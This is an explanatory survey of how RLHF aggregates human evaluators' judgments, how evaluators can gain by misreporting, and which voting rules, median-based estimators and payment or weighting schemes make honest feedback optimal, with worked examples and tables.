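# Strategic misreporting by the people who rate AI outputs, and aggregation rules that reward honest feedback

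## How evaluators' judgments are combined, and how a false report can pay

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's opinions of its outputs. A developer recruits evaluators to judge what the model writes, then trains the model to produce more of what they judged well. Because one model serves everybody, including people who disagree about what it should write, some procedure has to combine many judgments into one result. Any such procedure is an aggregation rule, even if the developer doesn't think of it as one. Social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, has a long literature on aggregation rules, much of it about voters who do better by casting a vote they don't believe in. Evaluators can be in the same position. Strategic misreporting means giving feedback that differs from one's true view to get a result one prefers.

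*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic procedure. The developer shows evaluators a prompt with a pair of outputs and asks which output they prefer (some variants ask for a ranking or numerical ratings). The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives each output a score, so that outputs people preferred tend to score higher. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the policy, the AI's rule for choosing outputs, towards outputs that score well.

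The reward model combines the evaluators' judgments. In the standard setup, it gets no record of who made which judgment, so it can't distinguish disagreement between two people from one person's indecision. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a reward model trained this way is open to evaluators who misreport, and they ask what form the misreporting would take. Is honesty still the best policy for an evaluator who cares how the finished model behaves, and who knows that other people will use it and that other evaluators will push for different behavior?

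### Ratings: the average and the median

Their example uses ratings from 0 to 10. Three evaluators honestly rate an output 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. The evaluator who rated it 3 thinks 5 is too high and suspects that the others like the output, so reports 0 instead. The average drops to 4, which is closer to the 3 that this evaluator considers right. A report of −3 would have brought the average to exactly 3, but the scale stops at 0.

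The evaluator gains nothing from the false report if the ratings are combined using the median, the middle report, instead of the average. The median of the honest ratings is 6, and it is still 6 when the false report makes the ratings 0, 6 and 6.

The median is strategyproof here, meaning that no evaluator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) explain why in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*. If an evaluator's true rating is below the median, reporting a lower one doesn't change the median. Reporting a higher one either leaves the median unchanged or raises it further from the true rating. The same reasoning applies in reverse to an evaluator above the median, and an evaluator whose true rating equals the median already has the ideal result.

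In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules have this property. Suppose a rule treats all *n* participants alike and never picks an option when everyone prefers another. On a one-dimensional scale, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the *n* reports and *n* − 1 numbers fixed in advance, often called phantom voters. Elkind and colleagues note that these rules also withstand coordinated lies by groups. The plain average is not one of these rules, but spacing the phantoms evenly along the scale gives a rule that approximates it.

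All of this depends on what the evaluator wants. Moulin's theorem assumes single-peaked preferences. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (Nakada and Yoshimura, 2026) defines these as preferences in which each person has one favourite point and, of two points on the same side of it, prefers the nearer. Conitzer and colleagues similarly assume in their example that the evaluator's only goal is to bring the median closer to his or her true rating.

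An evaluator might not fit this pattern. Suppose the scale measures how frankly a model should discuss some subject, and one evaluator wants a 3, would accept a 10, and considers anything in between worse than either. If the other two evaluators report 6 and 10, an honest report of 3 gives a median of 6, while a false report of 10 gives a median of 10, which this evaluator prefers.

A more serious problem for RLHF is that evaluators may care about which output the trained model produces, rather than the ratings themselves. Suppose three evaluators rate output X at 6, 4 and 9, and output Y at 5, 7 and 8. The medians are 6 for X and 7 for Y, so a policy that picks the higher-scoring output produces Y. The first evaluator, who gave X a 6 and Y a 5, prefers X. By reporting 10 for X instead, that evaluator raises X's median to 9, and the policy produces X. The evaluator is better off even though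 the median has moved away from their true rating of X. The result for a single rating therefore doesn't automatically carry over to a whole training pipeline.

Even where the median can be manipulated, doing so safely may require knowing many of the other reports. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, drops the single-peaked assumption and calls a lie safe if, given the reports the liar has already seen, it sometimes helps and never hurts. With an odd number *n* of voters, a safe lie under the median rule requires knowing at least (*n* + 1)/2 of the other reports, or 51 in a group of 101. Among rules in which each voter names one option, no rule that meets three mild fairness conditions has a higher threshold. An evaluator willing to risk a worse outcome needs less information.

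### Comparisons: the hidden Borda count

Most reward models learn from comparisons, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that an output with score *r* beats an output with score *s* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r* − *s*)). An output has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal and about a 73% chance when it leads by one point. Fitting the model aggregates the evaluators' judgments implicitly, by finding the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable.

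If evaluators compare every pair of outputs equally often, and each output can get its own score, the fitted scores rank the outputs by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats in each voter's ranking. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces versions of this result back to 1929 and gives a short proof. At the best fit, each output's average predicted win rate must equal its average win rate in the data, because otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit. Outputs with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so ranking outputs by score is the same as ranking them by how often they win, which is how Borda count ranks them.

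Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when evaluators differ, RLHF combines their judgments by Borda count. They also pointed out that evaluators can therefore have a reason to misreport, since voting theorists have long known that Borda count can give voters one.

In a small example, five evaluators each compare four outputs, A, B, C and D, in all six pairs. Three honestly rank them A, B, C, D, and the other two honestly rank them B, A, C, D. An output earns one point for each comparison it wins, so A beats B by 13 points to 12.

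Now suppose one of the two evaluators who favour B answers as if the ranking were B, C, D, A. This evaluator still truthfully says that B is better than A. The only false answers, two of the 30 comparisons, are that C and D are each better than A. As a result, A loses two points and B wins by 12 to 11.

| Output | Everyone honest | One evaluator buries A | All five bury their main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
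| A | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The last column shows the result if all five evaluators misreport in this way. The three supporters of A report A, C, D, B, and the two supporters of B report B, C, D, A. C wins, although all five think it is worse than both A and B. The strategy also works only because C and D are among the outputs. If A and B were the only two, a supporter of B could do no better than report that preference honestly.

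When everyone in the example reports honestly, no finite set of scores is best. Everyone puts D last, and when a comparison is unanimous, the model can always fit a little better by pushing the loser's score further down. A little label noise, enough that each output sometimes wins, removes the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues use regularisation, a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single finite solution and keeps the Borda order. In the example, the false report has the same effect as noise. Because it puts C and D above A, the fit is finite without any penalty, and it places B about 0.30 above A. The fitted model then predicts that people prefer B to A 57% of the time, even though three of the five evaluators ranked A above B.

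A lead of 0.30 can become a strong preference in the last step of training, when developers usually train the policy to maximise reward while penalising it for drifting from the original model. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution, which multiplies each output's original probability by e^(*βr*) and then rescales, where *r* is the output's score and *β* sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose *β* = 10 and the original model is equally likely to write A or B. After honest feedback, with a very light penalty on scores, A leads by about 0.41 and the trained model favours it by roughly 58 to 1. After the two false answers, B leads by 0.30 and the trained model favours it by about 20 to 1.

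The theorem linking reward models to Borda count covers an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a score for each output that can be set independently of the others. In a small simulation with invented utilities, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores stayed close to Borda count. But a working reward model is a neural network whose scores all depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a restricted model of this kind can score an output below another that every evaluator likes less.

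They also report that many developers first reduce the judgments on each pair to a majority verdict. This replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The lie in the example would have failed under this rule, because A still wins all three of its contests. Other lies can still succeed, since Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a false report.

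### Which false reports count

Bad feedback has several causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another. A strategic evaluator wants a particular kind of model and lies only because lying helps to get it. If the aggregation rule is changed so that lying no longer helps, this evaluator has no reason to lie. A saboteur wants the model to be worse, so a rule that rewards honesty in people with ordinary preferences gives a saboteur no reason to be honest. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases along these lines. Research on sabotage typically assumes that an attacker has corrupted some fraction of the data and tries to limit the damage, whereas research on strategic evaluators uses mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people behave well.

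Careless evaluators have no aim, and their errors are noise that more data will usually average out, unless the errors lean in one direction. The median offers some protection against all of these evaluators because, as Nakada and Yoshimura stress, it doesn't change when the most extreme reports move further out.

Honest disagreement is a separate problem, in which nobody has done anything wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. When asked, most of them truthfully say they don't want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grants less, and the students who needed to hear about them lose out. A rule that guaranteed honesty would not change this result, because the customers were already honest.

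For RLHF the definition of strategyproof needs some care, because even an honest evaluator's answers are partly random. Kleine Buening and colleagues measure evaluator *i*'s utility, *J*ᵢ, by how well the trained policy does on that evaluator's own true reward function. Misreporting means answering as though one had some other reward function. A training method is strategyproof if, for every evaluator, every false reward function and every possible set of data from the others,

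*J*ᵢ(honest report, others' data) ≥ *J*ᵢ(false report, others' data),

where both sides are averages over the randomness in evaluator *i*'s answers. The averaging stops the definition from treating someone who corrects an unlucky slip as a manipulator. A method is approximately strategyproof, or *ε*-strategyproof, if the inequality holds once one subtracts a stated small amount *ε* from the right-hand side. Lying can then gain an evaluator at most *ε*. That is weaker than it may sound: if lying costs nothing, a small gain is still a gain, and the guarantee is only as good as *ε* is small compared with what evaluators stand to win.

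*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of aggregation rules that developers train from data, includes strategic misreporting in its list of 18 unsolved problems. The problem is how to design incentives, feedback sampling and the aggregation rule together so that neither annotators nor users can steer a model towards harmful or partisan behaviour. Another problem on the list is how to defend against coalitions, under realistic limits on how many people collude and how much they know.

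## What theorems say when evaluators are not paid

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that very few voting rules ensure that voters can never gain by misreporting their preferences, so a developer who wants honest feedback has few rules to choose from. The economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the same theorem in 1975.

### The limits on voting rules

The theorem covers any rule that takes a ranking from each voter and picks a single winner without using chance. Under any such rule, either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, or one particular voter always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes, or there are at most two possible outcomes.

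Switching from rankings to ratings or comparisons doesn't help. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) derives the result from a more general one about procedures in which participants can submit any kind of input. Outside trivial cases, no such procedure gives every participant, whatever their preferences, an action that is best regardless of what the others do. The median rule for ratings is an exception only under the assumption that preferences are single-peaked.

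In a majority vote between two options, voters gain nothing by misreporting their preferences, because someone who prefers X and votes for Y either changes nothing or makes Y win. But a language model can answer a prompt in countless ways, so a developer can't normally treat all of training as a choice between two outcomes.

Letting the rule use chance helps a little. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered rules that turn rankings into a probability for each option. He called a rule "unilateral" if only one voter can affect the result, and "duple" if the result always comes from one fixed pair of options. He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a lottery over rules that are each unilateral or duple. One example is random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and chooses its top option. Another example draws two options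 at random and holds a majority vote between them.

Gibbard himself called these examples unattractive. If there are at least three options and we also require that an option never win when everyone prefers some other one, only lotteries over dictators remain. If we further require that there be no other lottery everyone would prefer, only a plain dictatorship remains. All these results assume rankings without ties. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the main result beyond rankings to other kinds of report.

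Some summaries replace "unilateral" with the narrower word "dictatorial", and the difference matters. For example, a rule could draw one evaluator by lot and then toss a coin between that evaluator's top two options. Nobody can gain by lying, and each coin toss depends on one person's ballot, but that person gets their second choice half the time. The rule is therefore a lottery over unilateral rules but not over dictatorships. Kleine Buening and colleagues use "dictatorial" in a proof about RLHF, which leaves a gap in the proof.

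### What strategyproofness costs in RLHF

Their paper starts with an example of manipulation. Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, judge outputs on two features. Output *a* has features (1/2, 1/2) and output *b* has features (3/4, 0). Ana puts weights (1, 0) on the features and Ben puts (0, 1), so *a* is worth 1/2 to each of them, while *b* is worth 3/4 to Ana and 0 to Ben. A method that maximises total welfare chooses *a*, for a total of 1.

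Now Ana reports weights (1, −1), as if she disliked the feature that Ben likes. Under these weights, *a* is worth 0 to her and *b* is still worth 3/4. The reported totals are 1/2 for *a* and 3/4 for *b*, so the method chooses *b*. Ana gains 1/4, Ben loses 1/2, and true total welfare falls from 1 to 3/4. With slightly different weights for Ben, the same lie also works against a method that maximises the welfare of the worst-off evaluator.

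The damage can be much greater. In another of their examples, one evaluator claims to care enormously about a feature that nobody, including the liar, cares about. The method then replaces an output that everyone else values highly with one that gives the liar a tiny benefit and the others nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues translate voting into RLHF to find out what must be given up to prevent strategic misreporting. They take a single prompt and turn each option on the ballot into a possible output with its own feature, so that evaluators can rank the outputs in any order. Each evaluator's favourite is worth 1, the second choice slightly less than 1, and everything else almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule. If that rule doesn't use chance, it must follow one fixed evaluator or always choose from one fixed pair of outputs.

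Both kinds of method can choose a poor output. Suppose the method follows Ana, and everyone else shares a favourite that is Ana's second choice. Ana's favourite can have a total value of only 1, while the shared one has a total value of almost *k*, where *k* is the number of evaluators. If the method instead chooses from a fixed pair, both outputs can be nearly worthless under some preferences. So however much data is collected, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or a tenth with ten evaluators.

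For methods that use chance, the proof uses a case where each evaluator has a different favourite but all have the same second choice. A randomly drawn dictator picks their own favourite, worth 1 in total, over the shared second choice, worth almost *k*. The term "dictatorial" is too narrow here, because the coin-toss rule picks the shared option half the time and so gets more than half of the best welfare.

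The bound still holds, as a different example shows. Each evaluator has many nearly tied favourites, only one of which is shared, and the shared one is at a random place among them. A rule that uses one evaluator's report at a time can't identify the shared favourite, so it usually doesn't select it.

With *k* evaluators, random dictatorship achieves at least 1/*k* of the maximum total value in expectation if no output has negative value for anyone. Each evaluator has a 1/*k* chance of being the dictator and getting their own favourite, which is worth at least as much to them as the output that is best overall.

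### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues then add assumptions under which a method can do better. Their method needs to know who gave each answer, which a standard reward model ignores. It has five steps:

1. Fit a separate reward function to each evaluator's *n* comparisons. The reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, so the result is a list of *d* weights, the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE).
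2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind that evaluator's answers. More comparisons make the region smaller.
3. Take one list of weights from each region and find the median for each feature separately. Repeat this for every possible selection and keep all the resulting medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of these medians. This is the pessimistic part.
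5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose the policy can set a single feature anywhere from −1 to 1, and three evaluators have known weights of −1, 1 and 2. The average weight is 2/3 and the median is 1. Both are positive, so either rule sets the feature to 1, and total welfare is 2. If the first evaluator reports −5 instead of −1, the average becomes −2/3, and an averaging rule sets the feature to −1, as that evaluator wanted. Total welfare drops to −2. The median is still 1 after the false report, so a median rule keeps the feature at 1 and total welfare at 2.

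When there are many features, the same argument applies to each, as long as the policy can set them independently. Only the sign of each median then matters. An evaluator on the winning side already has the best result for that feature, and one on the losing side can't change the sign by reporting a more extreme weight. The method would be fully strategyproof if it had everyone's exact reported weights.

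With real data it is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can flip a sign. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, evaluator *i* gains from lying at most

*C* · *κ*ᵢ · √((*d* + log(*k*/*δ*)) / *n*).

Here *C* is a constant, and *κ*ᵢ measures how well the pairs shown to evaluator *i* cover everything that a policy might do. The evaluator can't influence *κ*ᵢ, since it depends on the pairs and not on the answers. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. But *C* can be large, because in the proof it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. If rewards can range from −5 to 5, that factor is about 150.

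The loss in average welfare, compared with the best policy, is at most

*C* · √(*d* · log(*k*/*δ*) / *k*) + *C* · *k* · *κ*\* · √((*d* + log(*k*/*δ*)) / *n*),

where *κ*\* measures coverage of the best policy only. The left-hand term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and it is supposed to vanish as the number of evaluators grows. The right-hand term comes from estimation error and has an extra factor of *k*. Ignoring logarithms, doubling the number of evaluators without making this term worse takes four times as many comparisons from each of them, or eight times as many in all.

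### Where the assumptions fail

The guarantees assume that rewards are linear in features the developer knows in advance. If evaluators care about something the features leave out, the guarantees don't cover it.

The policy must also be able to set each feature independently of the others. This requirement excludes the voting problems behind the 1/*k* bound, so the bound does not apply to the method. It also excludes Ana and Ben's example, where mixing *a* and *b* can raise one feature only by lowering the other.

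The median can fail in such cases. In an example with the same two outputs, Ana's weights are (4, 1), Ben's are (1, 3), and a third evaluator, Carla, has (1, 0). The medians are (1, 1), so *a* scores 1, *b* scores 3/4, and the method picks *a*. If Ana reports (4, 0), the medians become (1, 0), *a* drops to 1/2, and *b* wins. Ana prefers this result because *b* is worth 3 to her and *a* is worth 2.5.

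The most troublesome assumption is that the median is close to the mean. Suppose 60% of evaluators have a weight of 1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of −3. The mean is −0.6 and the median is 1. The method sets the feature to 1, which gives an average welfare of −0.6, but setting it to −1 would have given +0.6. Adding evaluators doesn't help if they split the same way.

Yet the welfare bound implies that this loss should vanish. In their March 2025 preprint, Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on a lemma that the median approaches the mean as evaluators are added. The lemma's only condition is that extreme weights are rare enough (technically, that the distribution is sub-Gaussian). The 60/40 group meets that condition, since no weight exceeds 3 in absolute value, but its median does not approach the mean, so the lemma is false as stated. The proof treats weights well above the mean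 as a small minority, whereas 60% of the weights in this group are 1.6 above it. A correct version would need a further condition, such as a roughly symmetric distribution with plenty of evaluators near the middle. In the abstract of the published version, Kleine Buening and colleagues still state that the method converges to the optimal policy, and they name only coverage as a condition.

The bound on the gain from lying doesn't use the lemma, so it still holds. But the example shows a drawback of the median, which is that it isn't affected by how strongly the 40% feel. The same property makes it resistant to exaggeration.

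### Strategyproof rules in impact space

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask which aggregation rules are strategyproof. They assume that evaluators report their weights directly, setting aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy answers.

In the formal model, a deployed system answers a stream of queries, each a choice between two responses. Its impact is a list of numbers, one per feature, measuring how far its choices shift that feature compared with choosing at random. Suppose the only feature is warmth, and one response to each query is always two units warmer than the other. A system that picks the warmer response 80% of the time has an impact of 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. An evaluator with a weight of 1 on warmth gains 0.6, and one with a weight of −3 loses 1.8.

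Welfare is a complicated function of a model's parameters but a weighted sum of its impacts. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and that a model exists for every point inside it. A designer can therefore choose the impacts first and then find a model that produces them.

In this space, a rule is strategyproof exactly when each evaluator faces a menu of possible impacts that depends only on the other evaluators' reports, and the rule always picks that evaluator's favourite from the menu. In the example with weights of −1, 1 and 2, the median rule gives the first evaluator a menu with one item, because the other two evaluators' reports settle the sign. The averaging rule gives the same evaluator a menu with both settings, but an honest report gets the one they like less. This description doesn't tell a designer which menus fit together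 into a rule. Finding a full list of strategyproof rules is a long-standing open problem even for ordinary lotteries over a finite set of options.

Voting query by query is one family of rules that gives unpaid evaluators no reason to lie. For each query, the rule counts only which response each evaluator prefers, not by how much. It can combine these votes in any way, as long as extra votes never hurt a response. Each query is a two-option vote, so the argument for majority rule applies. An evaluator's welfare is the sum of their welfare on each query, so lying on one query can't help them on another.

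Random dictatorship belongs to this family, with each response's probability equal to its share of the votes. A single model that randomises its answers can give everyone the same expected welfare as a lottery over models trained for each evaluator, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

Ordinary RLHF comes close to this. If evaluators always choose the response they prefer, and the deployed model faces the same mix of queries that they judged, RLHF has the same effect as a vote on each query and is strategyproof. The earlier Borda example was different because the trained model would write only the highest-scoring output, so a false answer about C or D did not hurt the liar. Here the model will face those pairs too, so a false answer about them can hurt the evaluator who gives it. RLHF stops being strategyproof when honest answers are noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. An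 evaluator who would honestly choose a response 73% of the time does better by choosing it every time.

Query-by-query voting can be strategyproof even though Gibbard's theorem for rules with chance allows only lotteries over unilateral and duple rules. The theorem assumes that people can have any preferences over the final outcomes. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that welfare adds up across queries, which rules out, for example, caring about one answer only when the model gives a certain other answer. Restricting preferences in this way leaves fewer possible lies, so more rules are strategyproof.

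These rules don't beat the 1/*k* bound, because they offer no welfare guarantee of that kind. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare when a few people feel strongly and most people mildly disagree. The 1/*k* guarantee for random dictatorship required outputs that harm nobody, whereas here a model can leave people worse off than random choice would. Both results concern the worst case, and welfare may be higher under people's actual preferences.

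Wojtowicz and colleagues checked this on four sets of people's choices: which patient should get a kidney, where a charity should send food, whom a self-driving car should spare (the Moral Machine), and which chatbot response is better (Community Alignment). They fitted weights to each person's choices and calculated how much welfare a random dictatorship would lose compared with the best policy. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query. The last column shows how often the fitted weights correctly predicted choices left out of the fit.

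| Choices | Welfare lost | Majority margin | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food charity | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. In Community Alignment, random dictatorship kept 74% of the best welfare among 2,387 people, whereas 1/*k* would be about 0.04%. Some people ended up worse off than under random choice, as also happened under ordinary RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare. Setting a minimum welfare for each person could prevent this, but it would lower the average and reintroduce a reason to lie, since anyone who exaggerates how much a policy hurts them gets more protection.

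These are calculations from recorded choices, and they don't test whether anyone would lie. The Moral Machine figure is also unreliable. On a standard measure that penalises confident mistakes, the fitted weights predicted people's choices worse than a coin toss would. Such errors can make people look more divided than they are, so the true loss may be smaller than 41.8%.

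## Paying or weighting evaluators so that honesty pays

Gibbard's theorem assumes that people may rank the possible outcomes in any order. That assumption fails once an outcome includes what each person pays, because everyone prefers to pay less. Economists usually assume that a person's utility is the model's value to them, measured in money, minus what they pay. With preferences restricted this way, a rule can be strategyproof without a dictator. It can also pick the option with the highest total value, which the 1/*k* bound rules out for unpaid evaluators.

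### Charging people for what they cost others

The best-known rule of this kind is VCG, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each evaluator reports how much every option is worth to them in money, and the rule picks the option *x*\* with the highest total. Write *B*₋ᵢ(*x*) for the total value that everyone except evaluator *i* reports for option *x*. Evaluator *i* then pays

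max*ₓ* *B*₋ᵢ(*x*) − *B*₋ᵢ(*x*\*).

The left-hand term is the value the others could have had if *i* had not taken part, and the right-hand term is the value they actually get. Evaluator *i* can't influence the left-hand term. The rest of *i*'s utility is *i*'s own true value for *x*\* plus everyone else's reported value for it, so *i* wants the rule to maximise that sum, which it does if *i* reports honestly.

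In the example of Ana and Ben, output *a* is worth 1/2 to each of them, and output *b* is worth 3/4 to Ana and nothing to Ben. If both are honest, the rule picks *a*. Ben would have got *a* even without Ana, so she pays nothing and ends up with 1/2. If she lies to get *b*, Ben loses 1/2, so she pays 1/2 and ends up with 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. Lying now leaves her 1/4 worse off than honesty, whereas without the payment she would have gained 1/4.

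Ben pays something even when everyone is honest. Without him, Ana would have had *b*, so his presence leaves her worse off by 1/4, and he pays that amount.

### Groups that share a model

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine several groups, such as hospitals in the same city, that share one fine-tuned model and its cost. Each group reports a whole reward model and its number of members. The developer then trains the model that maximises the total value to all members, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

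Without payments, this invites lies. Suppose a group gives every output some positive value but likes some outputs more than others. Sun and colleagues prove that the group can always gain by understating its value for the output it likes least, whatever the other groups report. (The proof assumes that the trained model gives every output some chance of appearing.)

Sun and colleagues' remedy is a version of VCG. Group *i* pays the difference between how well the others would do under a model trained without group *i* and how well they do under the actual model, with the drift penalty included in both. Sun and colleagues prove that a group does best by honestly reporting both its reward model and its size. No honest group ends up with negative utility, and the developer never has to pay a group. If the reward models the developer uses differ from the reported ones by at most *ε* on any output,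 a group with *w* members can gain at most 2*wε* by misreporting its reward model.

For the usual drift penalties, any two payment rules that make honesty optimal can differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The method requires an objective that adds up across groups, so it doesn't cover training that maximises the welfare of the worst-off group.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on the language model LLAMA2-7B. In one task, one group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted funny ones. In another, the groups disagreed about what makes a good summary. The groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To save computation, the researchers trained a model for each group, blended the two in various proportions, and chose the best blend for the reported preferences. They had one group overstate its size or claim to dislike whatever the other group liked.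 Both lies got the group a model it valued more, but once the charge was subtracted, the group did best by reporting honestly in every case.

They give exact figures for a simulation built from scores in an earlier paper. Its three groups have 4, 5 and 3 members and want helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, respectively. In the table, the helpfulness group misstates its size while the others are honest. A group's ideal model is worth 1 to each of its members.

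| Size claimed (true size 4) | Value to the group | Charge | Value minus charge | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

By claiming 12 members, the group gets its ideal model and reduces total welfare by 42%. With the charge, the same claim leaves the group with a heavy loss.

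In another simulation, with five groups and ten possible outputs, one group told small lies by moving a little of its reported reward from its least favourite output to its favourite. When it moved 0.1, the model's value to the group rose by about 0.018, but the group's utility after the charge fell by about 0.0056. When it moved 0.001, the value rose by about 0.001 and the utility fell by only 0.00001. Slight exaggeration is never profitable under this rule, but the loss is so tiny that even a weak outside motive could be enough to cause it. The researchers scripted all these lies, so the results show how the payment formula affects a liar, but not whether real groups would respond to it.

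Calculating the charges also takes a lot of computation. Each group's charge depends on a model trained without that group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest using checkpoints saved during the main run instead, which requires no extra training but gives up the strict guarantee. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but the developer may then owe some groups money.

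VCG can also stop being strategyproof when the chosen option is not the best one, which is a problem if training doesn't find the best model. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) reject VCG for this reason in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*. Their auction, MOSAIC, lets advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply. It generates several candidate replies and picks one at random, favouring those that advertisers value and that the original model would be likely to write. Instead of VCG payments, it uses a formula from the economist Jean-Charles Rochet, which keeps honesty optimal however few candidates there are. Sun and colleagues' rule can avoid the problem by choosing the best model from a fixed list, provided that nobody's report affects what is on the list.

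### Charging for opinions

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has evaluators show how strongly they favour each answer by dividing a probability of 1 among the answers. In its example, one evaluator's true preferences for two answers are 0.6 and 0.4, and everyone else reports 0.2 and 0.8. The aggregation rule takes the lowest number each answer received, here 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales these to 1/3 and 2/3. If the first evaluator instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the lowest numbers become 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4, exactly the result that evaluator wanted.

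To prevent this, Park and colleagues use a rule that picks the result with the smallest total distance from the evaluators' reported opinions. Each evaluator pays the amount by which their report increases the others' total distance from the result. They prove that honesty is then optimal whatever the others report, if each evaluator wants to minimize the sum of their payment and the distance between the result and their true opinion.

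That last condition matters a great deal. Suppose two evaluators give the first of two answers 0.6 and 0.2, and distance is the squared difference. The rule takes the average, 0.4. The first evaluator pays 0.04 for pulling the result away from the other's rating and loses another 0.04 because the result isn't 0.6, for a total of 0.08. Reporting 0.8 would move the result to 0.5. The evaluator would then lose only 0.01 from distance but pay 0.09, for a total of 0.10, so reporting 0.6 honestly is better.

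Now suppose this evaluator cares three times as much about the result as the formula assumes. Their total loss, from the result plus the charge, is 3 × 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.16 if they are honest and 3 × 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.12 if they lie. They are better off lying because the charge is too low for someone who cares that much. Evaluators report what they think of the answers, but not how much money they would give up to get the result they want, so the developer has to guess. Sun and colleagues' rule has the same weakness, since it puts every group's reward model on the same scale.

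The developer learns even less from ordinary comparisons. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies this problem for resource allocation, where participants compare possible allocations and never state their costs. Park and colleagues support their payment rule with a theorem but do not test it in their experiments, which compare ways of learning reward models from people who disagree.

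### Weights instead of money

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that payments involve complicated billing and that the existing schemes treat feedback as a one-off. Their method rewards evaluators with influence over later rounds. In each round, evaluators look at pairs of responses and report the probability that one is better than the other. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports, trains the model on it and releases the model. Customers' experience then reveals which response was really better. The developer multiplies each evaluator's weight by

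1 − *α* × (the evaluator's average squared error),

where *α* is a small number. Someone who believes that a response has a 70% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, and 0.30 from reporting 1. No report has a lower expected error than the honest one, so an evaluator who wants as much weight as possible should be honest.

The exact formula for updating weights matters. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), an extended version, examines Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that multiplies weights by e^(−*η* × squared error) for some learning rate *η*. Hedge's formula looks almost the same, but it lets an evaluator whose belief is above 50% gain by exaggerating that belief.

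Hao and Duan measure the method's performance by its regret, which is the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the evaluator who turns out to be the most accurate. With *N* evaluators and *T* rounds, they prove that regret is at most

3 · √(*T* · ln *N* / 2).

Because this regret bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds, regret per round shrinks towards zero, though this can take many rounds. With five evaluators, the bound is about 0.27 per round after 100 rounds, which is too weak to be useful because answering 0.5 every time has a squared error of 0.25. After 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.027 per round.

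The median was strategyproof in the earlier rating example because evaluators wanted it to be close to their own view. It does badly in Hao and Duan's 2024 model, where evaluators want their own report to be the one the system uses. An evaluator with an unusual view has no chance of being the median if they report honestly, so they do better by moving their report towards the others. In equilibrium, everyone reports the same number, which may not be what any of them believes.

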